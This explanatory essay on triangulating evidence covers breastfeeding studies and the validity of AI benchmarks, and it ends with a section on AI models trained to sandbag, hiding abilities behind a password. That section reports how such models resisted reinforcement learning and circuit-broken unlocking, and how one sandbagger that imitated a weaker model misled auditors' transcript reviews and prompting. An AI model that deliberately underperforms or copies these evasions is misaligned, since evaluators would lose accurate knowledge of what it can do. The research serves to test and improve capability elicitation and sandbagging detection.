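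After adjustment, the link with IQ was no weaker in Brazil than in England. English children breastfed for at least six months scored 8.4 points higher than those breastfed for less than a month, and adjustment cut this to 2.9. Because adjustment removed two thirds of the difference, better measures of class might remove the rest. In Pelotas, adjustment only reduced the difference from 6.7 points to 5.7. Brion and colleagues also cite a study from the Philippines, where poorer mothers breastfed more. Class should have lowered breastfed children's scores there, but they still did better on cognitive tests.

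The English links with BMI and blood pressure are in the direction that class would produce, and they did not clearly reappear in Pelotas. For blood pressure, the Pelotas sample was too small to rule out the English estimates, which fall within its intervals. Brion and colleagues therefore added a pooled analysis of more than 10,000 people in five low- and middle-income countries. In that analysis, longer breastfeeding was associated with very slightly higher BMI and blood pressure, and chance was unlikely to explain the contrast with England (p ≤ 0.005 for each outcome). The pooled analysis used nine categories of breastfeeding duration instead of four, so only the directions of the associations can be compared.

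### How much the trial adds

The Belarusian trial, PROBIT, enrolled 17,046 healthy babies in 1996 and 1997. Investigators randomly assigned 16 maternity hospitals to a breastfeeding support program and 15 to continue their usual care, which broke the link between breastfeeding and social class. At three months, 43.3% of babies in the support group were having only breast milk, compared with 6.4% in the usual-care group, according to *Prospective associations of parental smoking, alcohol use, marital status, maternal satisfaction*, a later study of the same children.

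The trial supports Brion and colleagues' findings less strongly than they suggest. They treat it as the gold standard and conclude that it confirms all their findings, but its confidence interval for the effect on IQ includes zero. The interval is wide despite the nearly 14,000 children followed up, because the investigators randomized whole hospitals and scores varied greatly between hospitals.

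The program changed how about 37% of babies were fed, so if each of them gained the 2.9 IQ points seen in England, the average difference between the groups would be roughly 1.1 points. With the Brazilian figure, it would be 2.1. The trial's interval contains both values and zero. The English results for BMI and systolic blood pressure imply differences of about −0.17 and −0.4, which the trial's intervals also contain. These estimates ignore babies whose mothers breastfed for longer but not exclusively, so the expected differences could be somewhat larger. Even then, the trial had little power to test the English blood pressure result, and the case against an effect on blood pressure depends mostly on the comparison between countries.

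The trial's results were also public by 2008, three years before Brion and colleagues published their comparison, so the comparison agreed with results that were already known rather than predicting them.

### What later studies changed

The case against a protective effect on body weight has become stronger. Lawlor and colleagues returned to the question with a negative control, an outcome that the same confounders affect but breastfeeding plausibly cannot. They used parents' reports of pigeons or mice getting into the home. In the English cohort, breastfed children were less likely to be obese at age seven, but they were also less likely, by the same margin, to live in homes with pigeons, and more likely to live in homes with mice. The obesity result therefore probably reflects the kind of home the children grew up in. PROBIT again found no effect on BMI at age 11.5, and in adolescence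 the children in the promotion group were more likely to be overweight.

Some evidence goes the other way. *Effect and Concern of Breastfeeding in Infants*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which longer breastfeeding was associated with 26% lower odds of overweight or obesity, regardless of a country's income level. A country's income is only a loose guide to whether its richer mothers breastfeed more, which Brion and colleagues had measured directly, so this consistency is weaker evidence than the kind they were looking for. Publication bias may also have contributed to the result, since Lawlor and colleagues mention signs of it in an earlier meta-analysis of breastfeeding and BMI.

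The effect on IQ has held up but now looks smaller than the trial first suggested. An earlier meta-analysis of 14 observational studies had put it at 3.5 points. Horta (2015) found 2.62 points in studies that controlled for the mother's IQ, which neither the English nor the Brazilian analysis had done. *Association between breastfeeding and intelligence, educational attainment, and income* (2015) followed an older Pelotas cohort, born in 1982, to the age of 30. Pujol-Mazzini (2015) reported in *Study reveals link between breastfeeding and high IQ* that people breastfed for over a year scored up to four points higher than those breastfed for a month or less. This cohort adds less evidence than one from another city would have, because an unmeasured factor that distorts results in Pelotas could affect both cohorts.

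The most informative additional evidence comes from PROBIT's own follow-ups. At age 6.5, the promotion group scored 7.5 points higher on the verbal part of the IQ test, but the pediatricians who gave the test knew which group each child belonged to. At 16, the participants took a computerized test instead. Yang, Martin and colleagues found little sign of a benefit overall and a verbal advantage of only about 1.4 points (*Breastfeeding during infancy and neurocognitive function in adolescence*, 2018). The earlier testers may have scored the promotion group generously, or the benefit may have faded. If the 37% of babies whose feeding changed account for the whole 1.4 points, they gained just under four points each on average, which is close to the observational estimates. A gain of a few points, perhaps mainly in verbal ability, fits the evidence better than zero or the original estimate of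 5.9.

### Guessed biases and different questions

The method depends on knowing the direction of each bias, which researchers often have to guess. Higher social position went with lower BMI in England but with higher BMI in Pelotas, Brazil. Researchers who assumed the English pattern also held in Pelotas would have got the direction of the bias wrong there. Experts are also only partly reliable when they estimate the size of a bias. Slides published by EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, report good agreement between expert opinion and data on flaws in trials, but only for some kinds of flaw.

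Lawlor and colleagues also compare observational studies, drug trials and Mendelian randomization studies of blood pressure and heart disease. Mendelian randomization uses inherited gene variants as a natural experiment, because parents pass them on more or less at random. All three methods found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Lawlor and colleagues expected the observational studies and the trials to exaggerate the effect and the genetic studies to be about right, so the genetic estimate should have been the smallest, but it was the largest.

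The estimates probably differ because the three approaches measured different quantities. The trials lowered blood pressure for an average of 4.6 years, the observational studies followed people for about 13, and the gene variants had acted for a lifetime, or about 55 years. The effect grew with the length of exposure. Gutierrez and colleagues describe the same pattern for cholesterol, where the effect in trials is roughly 40% of the genetic effect. This explanation is convincing because the pattern recurs. But a researcher who can choose between bias and duration as the explanation after seeing the results can reconcile almost any set of estimates, so it is better to write down the expected direction of each bias first.

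PROBIT and the observational studies also address different questions. The trial tested a breastfeeding support program, and *Causal effects of breastfeeding promotion on child health* notes that the mothers had already said they intended to breastfeed. The trial compared more breastfeeding with less, not breast milk with formula from birth. The program also raised the children's weight for their age. If better nutrition also produced the other benefits, those benefits may not occur in places where the alternative to breast milk is good formula.

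Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, warns that when results differ between populations, the cause may be bias or a real difference in the effect. Brion and colleagues considered whether different substitutes for breast milk in England and Brazil could explain their results. They thought this unlikely, because the difference would have to affect BMI and blood pressure but not IQ. That is plausible, though, since a richer formula could affect a child's weight without affecting intelligence.

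Researchers can also choose studies to fit the conclusion they want. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several negative controls and reports only the one that suits the hypothesis. They suggest preregistering the plan, though they say the benefits and drawbacks of preregistration are still poorly understood. Wolters recommends involving different investigators as well as different methods. The breastfeeding case falls short of this, because Lawlor and Davey Smith helped write both the 2011 comparison and the later paper that uses it as an example.

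### Attempts at a formal procedure

Some recent proposals set stricter procedures for reaching the judgement. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises researchers to choose complementary approaches in advance and carry them out together, instead of collecting finished studies afterwards. In *The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence*, Tonia, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out rules for meetings at which a panel weighs human and animal studies of mental illness. Panel members declare their conflicts of interest beforehand. The people who gathered the evidence present it and answer questions but take no active part in weighing it. If an earlier meeting is needed to settle the plan, its members see preliminary results only in a form that hides whether they support the hypothesis, much as physicists do in blind analysis. The project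 has held three of the main meetings so far, too few to show whether the rules lead to better conclusions.

Other proposals produce a numerical estimate. *A quantitative approach to evidence triangulation* (2024) estimates the direction and size of each study's bias, corrects for it and then pools the results. Its example is whether beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots, prevents heart disease. Thirteen observational studies suggested a 17% lower risk, while five trials and a genetic study found almost no effect. After correction, all three kinds of study agreed, with a pooled relative risk of 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02). This is an easy test of the method, because the trials were so precise that weighting the three original estimates by their precision, without any correction, also gives about 1.00. Corrections can also go wrong when biases interact. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Reducing bias in research*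 notes that current software corrects for one type of bias at a time, which may not suit observational studies with several biases at once.

Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026), in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty*, try to let the data decide how far to trust each method. The assumptions behind a method sometimes have a consequence that researchers can check, for example that two variables should be unrelated once a third is held fixed. For each method k, they measure the departure from that consequence, β_k, which is zero if the consequence holds. The method's estimate then gets a weight proportional to

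exp(−(β_k / a)²),

where a sets how harshly the formula penalizes a departure. Suppose a is 0.1, one method is sound with β = 0, and two are faulty with β = 0.2. The weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.018 : 0.018, so the sound method gets about 96% of the total. The error of the combined estimate is then at most about 1/28 of the worst single method's error. Unlike a majority vote, this works even when most of the methods are wrong.

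In practice, researchers have to estimate each β_k from limited data, so the result becomes unstable if a is very small. The guarantee also requires at least one method to be both correct and testable. Some assumptions can't be tested with the available data, and a faulty method can pass its check if the background assumptions behind the check are false.

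## Psychology's test for shared method, applied to AI benchmarks

Epidemiologists can sometimes check an observational study against a randomized trial. Psychologists who test people for honesty or intelligence have no equivalent, because nobody can observe those traits directly. They can only compare one test with another, and two tests may agree because they measure the same trait or because they work in the same way. If a teacher rates pupils on honesty and then on courtesy, the ratings will probably correlate, partly because teachers tend to give the pupils they like high ratings on everything.

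Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and call score differences that come from the method "method variance". To estimate it, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

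### A small matrix with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test many AI models on chemistry and on planning. Each skill has a multiple-choice test and a written test that another AI model grades. On every test, 20% of the variance in scores comes from general ability, 15% from the particular skill, 45% from how well a model handles the format, and 20% from noise. If these sources are independent, the correlation between two tests equals the share of variance they have in common.

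| | Chemistry, multiple choice | Planning, multiple choice | Chemistry, written | Planning, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Planning, multiple choice | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Chemistry, written | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Planning, written | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation between two runs of the same kind of test.

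Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. The evidence for it here is that the two chemistry tests correlate at 0.35, as do the two planning tests. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits correlate less than tests of the same trait. The matrix meets the easier version of this requirement, since 0.35 is higher than the 0.20 correlation between tests that share neither skill nor format. It fails the harder version, because tests of different skills in the same format correlate at 0.65. A researcher with only the two multiple-choice tests might take that correlation to mean that chemistry and planning are much the same ability, although more than two thirds of it comes from the format.

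Many of the real matrices Campbell and Fiske collected were worse. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A well-known test of social intelligence failed for a different reason. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait.

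### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Developers of AI benchmarks rarely make such comparisons. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities. To compare models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Among the articles that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers would contest. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

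In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then gave each benchmark a concept label. They used the label from HELM, an earlier large study, if it had classified the benchmark, and grouped the rest by the wording of the articles that introduced them. For example, a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" both became "safety detection". This produced four capability concepts and seven safety concepts, some of them very broad.

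The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best model from the median one, and four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because of the answer format. On one of these last four, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words. Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

For each remaining pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models on a scale from −1 to 1. They then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same concept with the average for pairs with different concepts. Models from one family tend to have similar scores, so counting them as independent would make the results look too certain. The researchers therefore used a bootstrap over families, in which they drew families at random with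 repeats allowed, kept all the models in each family drawn, and recalculated the correlations many times to see how much they varied.

They also ran a test on individual answers, using the 37 benchmarks with answers marked simply right or wrong. It assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They then used each fit to predict the 20% of answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, the fit with separate θs should predict better.

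| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Which concepts separated

Treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities helped less than treating two reasoning benchmarks as separate abilities. The rankings showed the same pattern. Leaving out summarization, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than those with different labels (the difference was 0.00). The published intervals for the answer-level results are very narrow, but they come from resampling questions, so they don't show how much the results would change with other models.

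Summarization did separate from the other capabilities, though this may be an effect of the scoring method. Only two benchmarks measured it, and both used a word-overlap score that no other benchmark in the analysis used.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs labeled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for such disagreement: neither test works, one test measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. All three may apply to bias, and there is good evidence that one bias test measures something else.

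That test is BBQ, which asks, for example, whether Maria or John is strong after stating only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (0.07 to 0.23). It was also the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer that improves a model's reasoning could therefore appear to have reduced its bias.

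Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were the most clearly distinct. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. AI graders scored both kinds of test, and this shared format should have raised the correlation, so it can't explain the negative result. The two may still reflect a single tendency scored in opposite directions, since a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score on refusal and fail over-refusal. The formula with one θ cannot represent an inverse relationship, which may account for part of the large gain in the table.

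### How much the format matters

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a shared format predicts similar rankings better than a shared concept does. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal by format into multiple choice, free answers that must match a fixed text, and free answers graded by an AI model. In a regression on both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they distinguished only between AI grading and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

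This is weaker evidence for method variance than it looks. In that comparison, only refusal benchmarks used an AI grader, and all but one of them did. Sorting by grader is therefore almost the same as separating refusal from reasoning and comprehension, and those probably differ for reasons unrelated to grading. The one multiple-choice refusal benchmark does support the researchers' view, because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests, but it is a single case.

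Their comparison of bias tests is more convincing because several benchmarks measured both racial and gender bias, which is close to the design that Campbell and Fiske wanted. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72 between the correlations. Anyone who relied on one of these benchmarks would learn more about how models respond to its design than about gender bias in general.

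Most of the findings held when the researchers split the models by release date or changed the default AI grader. A problem that affects all the models is harder to rule out. The tests allowed only five tokens (roughly, short pieces of words) for a multiple-choice answer. This left no room to work through a problem in writing, so the tests may understate what many models can do. The scoring also mixed willingness to answer with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

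### High correlations almost everywhere

Epoch AI found a similar lack of separation in a different set of 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give 15 benchmarks and swap the two category figures, apparently by mistake.) The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this agreement to combine many scores into one.

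Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with so few, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The range of release dates is a bigger problem, as Epoch AI acknowledges. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank the newer model above the older one.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that among models released at the same time, skill in chemistry and skill in planning are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. Over several years, the average of each rises steadily by 6. The rise adds a variance of 6²/12 = 3 to each skill, so across the period they correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the sample covers a period in which each average rises by only 1, the correlation is about 0.08. A correlation of 0.73 across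 several generations of models can therefore occur even when two skills are almost unrelated within a generation.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and compared their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, so size explains part of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

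### A factor model of the scores

Kearns then used a factor model, the standard tool in psychology for estimating hidden traits from many test scores. In its basic form,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each task, and e is error specific to the task. If the model fits well, two tests of the same ability should have large weights on the same factor, and a test of something else should not.

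The basic version produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, so he let the abilities depend on the logarithm of size. He also rescaled the scores, because accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve from chance level to a perfect score. The dominant factor then split into three large ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some common sense, and keeping track of several steps.

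Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size, but his own results don't quite support this. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same as with size included, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have split the general factor. All three factors also rose with size. His model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

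Other factor studies disagree about the number of abilities. Kearns describes one that found three in 29 models. Another, of 591 models, settled on two: a general ability that affected every benchmark, and a narrower one that combined reading and writing with specialized knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a borderline second one that goes with being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models tested and to narrow sets of benchmarks.

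### General ability or shared method

High correlations everywhere could mean that models have one general ability that grows with size and training and helps with every task. Some evidence supports this. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who summarized seven benchmarks in three numbers and used them to predict performance on other, more complex tasks. The three numbers were better predictors than the amount of computing power used in training.

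But the benchmarks also share a lot of method. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Public questions can leak into training data. Even without leaks, developers who keep trying to raise their scores on popular tests will favor techniques that suit those tests. Bean and colleagues cite a large drop in scores when researchers replaced the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with new ones of the same kind. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found "local dependence" among the questions on a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models, meaning that answers to some questions correlate more strongly than the ability under test can explain.

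Campbell and Fiske faced the same ambiguity in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both words and pictures. A general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, while format accounted for about 21% and subject for about 11%. The general factor might have reflected practical experience that helped with both subjects, the multiple-choice answer sheets that all the tests used, or differences in how hard people tried. They called the factor "uninterpretable" until someone added more varied methods and traits.

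The invented matrix has this problem too. Tests with neither skill nor format in common still correlate at 0.20, which came from general ability. Every number in the matrix would be the same if models had no general ability, but questions from all four tests had leaked and differences in how much each model memorized accounted for the same 20% of the variance. Removing the largest common factor, as Desai and colleagues suggest doing next, would show whether narrower abilities exist beneath it, but not what that factor was, because the calculation removes general ability and shared method alike.

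### Data that would separate them

Researchers could add a third method without the suspected fault, such as private practical tasks in chemistry and planning, with new material and human graders. If general ability produces the 0.20 correlation, multiple-choice chemistry should still correlate at about 0.20 with practical planning, but if leaks produce it, the correlation should disappear. Researchers could also isolate the effect of leaks by testing the same skill with public and private questions in the same format, and the effect of format by putting the same questions in several formats. The models would need to be of similar size and age, or the common trend would produce its own correlations.

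Even with better tests, the supply of models limits this method. Campbell and Fiske's method assumes an adequate sample of individuals, but AI models are often closely related. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, or about 70 models per architecture. If scores among models with the same architecture correlate at 0.8, the formula for correlated estimates from the first section makes each group equivalent to about 1.25 independent models, and the whole leaderboard to about 80. Desai and colleagues' 31 families came from only 15 developers, and their bootstrap treated Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, all from Alibaba, as unrelated. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would distort the sample further.

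Testing more models of the same kind would not solve this. If every developer trains on similar text and works towards the same public tests, chemistry and planning scores will rise together in every family, and adding families will not show why. The breastfeeding researchers went to Pelotas because feeding there had little to do with social class, and AI researchers similarly need models in which the usual links are weak. A developer could train several small models from scratch, leaving most of the chemistry out of one and most of the multiple-choice questions out of another. If the model with less chemistry did worse on chemistry in every format but just as well on planning, the two would be at least partly separate abilities, even if their scores correlate closely in commercial models.

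## Models with hidden abilities: prompting, probes and fine-tuning compared

Researchers could check their benchmarks with a model trained on very little chemistry, because they would know it is weak in that subject. To check elicitation methods, they need a model with a known ability that it doesn't show when asked. They can then measure how much of that ability each method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with hidden abilities by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Suppose one of these password-locked models scores 80% with the password and 30% without it. A method that raises the score to 70% without using the password has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80% of the gap.

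### Worked solutions and rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code, then tried to unlock them by fine-tuning on correct solutions. For tasks with long answers, a single worked solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is only a letter and carries little information. Fine-tuning on solutions from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

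The solutions had to be good, however. Locked models trained on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many solutions they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with answers from an earlier Claude. Solutions written by human experts would have the same limitation for a model that is better than the experts.

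They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This requires a way to grade answers but no worked solutions. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that was rarely right, which left training few correct attempts to strengthen. Jang, Falck and colleagues later made models that resisted reinforcement learning (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026), although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored their abilities.

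### Steering and a harder lock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern. They tested ordinary password-locked models and models made harder to unlock by "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's ability.

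The length of the answer probably explains the difference. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, while a program is a long text whose parts have to fit together. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the activations of one of the original circuit-broken models. They recovered 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favored. But much of the text it wrote was incoherent, and they recovered 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

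The scrambling happens again at every step, so later layers undo a fixed change to the activations. Fine-tuning can change the weights that do the scrambling, though it doesn't always succeed. When Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap.

For ordinary locks, they overturned the earlier result on steering. Their method, which they call grafting, replaces an activation h with

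h − (h · v)v + tv.

Here v is a direction of length one that separates the locked state from the unlocked state, and t is the model's position along v when the password is present. The formula replaces the current position with t. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at 68, and the ability returned abruptly at around 30. Setting the position to zero, a common kind of steering, therefore fell short of the threshold and recovered only about a quarter to a third of the gap.

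Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven locked models, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password. On three of the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The earlier comparison therefore showed only that one way of steering fails.

But this comparison favors grafting, because grafting takes v and t from pairs of runs with and without the password, and an auditor wouldn't have the password. Without it, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning needs correct answers instead of a password, and for many tests those are easier to get. In November, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still described fine-tuning as the most widely adopted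 approach.

### A blind test with five models

The researchers in these experiments knew which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, a team of auditors had to work this out. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task with a password than without it. The other three were honest, and the red team's changes were not allowed to lower their scores by more than five points on any test in the game. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to mislead the auditors.

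The auditors were a blue team of the same size. The tests covered general reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the other four models. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models on up to sixteen worked solutions from a stronger model.

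To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each honest model. A referee also had to rate the clarity of the team's evidence for every accusation at least 4 out of 7. The last two columns of the table give the team's probability estimates.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
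| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly without training and two with it, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half correct. After the first phase, it called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Its one correct classification without training, of Oak, was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging in hacking, but the team was less confident of that (75%) than of its most confident claim about Oak, that it was sandbagging in general reasoning (92%), which was false.

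### Misleading agreement in the first phase

The blue team's readers and automated tools searched the transcripts for mistakes that looked deliberate. They found none in Cedar's, because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model closely, so it made the mistakes that such a model would make. The honest models' quirks, however, looked like sabotage. One automated tool flagged Baobab's science score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. The team also suspected Yew, a copy of the same Llama model they were using as their honest comparison, partly because they expected the models under test to be more capable than that.

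The team also tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. Some prompts, such as Bible verses, should have made no difference to an honest model. But honest models improved too, each with different prompts, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

Transcripts and prompting both indicated that Cedar was the safest of the five models. But both methods depend on what a model writes, and the red team had trained Cedar to write like a weaker model. This caused the same error in both methods, so their agreement added little evidence that Cedar was the safest.

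The probes gave a different result from the other two methods. The team had trained them to tell apart a model's activations when it played an honest character and when it played a dishonest one. Across many tests, the probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the comparison model, and no other model scored so consistently high. The majority rule that Du Bois used for family incomes would have cleared Cedar by two methods to one, and the blue team in effect did the same.

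The team had some reason to distrust the probes. They also reacted to Baobab's quirks of wording, and they gave Maple high scores that disappeared when the researchers later used a broader set of ordinary conversations as the baseline. On Oak the probes failed altogether. When the team instructed Oak to sandbag, the scores did not rise as its performance fell, so the team rightly ignored the probes there. Even on Cedar, the probe scores at tic-tac-toe were, oddly, often higher when the model played well than when it blundered.

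In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the same methods mostly worked. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The final game was much harder because it included honest models with quirks and sandbaggers that closely imitated weaker models. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed, so the games mainly show how methods can fail.

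### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the team fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one worked solution to a task. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team correctly changed its mind. The team ran out of time to train any model on a hacking exercise, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding instead. Oak's hacking did not improve, and the team wrongly cleared it. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points.

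Training on a single solution to the right kind of task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Cedar held back on many tasks, and the solution could often come from a different task. For example, training on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak held back on only one kind of task, and training on other kinds had no effect.

The same training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained ten points in science, and the comparison model gained ten on some of the reasoning tasks. The size of the gain also doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so about 22 points of the gain from training came from something else.

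Training can also raise the scores of honest models, which is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging, especially if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag, and that training raises the scores of all sandbaggers and 20% of honest models by at least ten points. Out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would then show this gain, so only about a fifth of the models that show it would be sandbagging.

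The false alarms matter much less when estimating capability, because the higher score is a valid estimate as long as the training didn't teach the skill. Training on one worked solution can hardly teach a model graduate-level science, but it can teach it to play tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always makes the same replies. Most models rose to nearly 100% in that tic-tac-toe test.

Detecting sandbagging is still worthwhile. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. Removing it through training is also not always practical, because external testers often can't train a developer's model and perfect solutions to open-ended research tasks are hard to write.

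Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, later wrote that the game may have drawn the line between sandbagging and honest failure in the wrong place. A password-locked model is not structurally different from an honest model that testers have prompted badly, since both do better after some change to the prompt. If so, some of the models that raised false alarms really were underperforming, but for an innocent reason. The blue team would have been wrong to call those models sandbaggers but right that their scores were too low.

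### Knowledge that a probe can read

Models can also know more than they show when nobody has trained them to hide anything. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this for simple facts. For each question they collected right and wrong answers, scored every answer by some method and calculated

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

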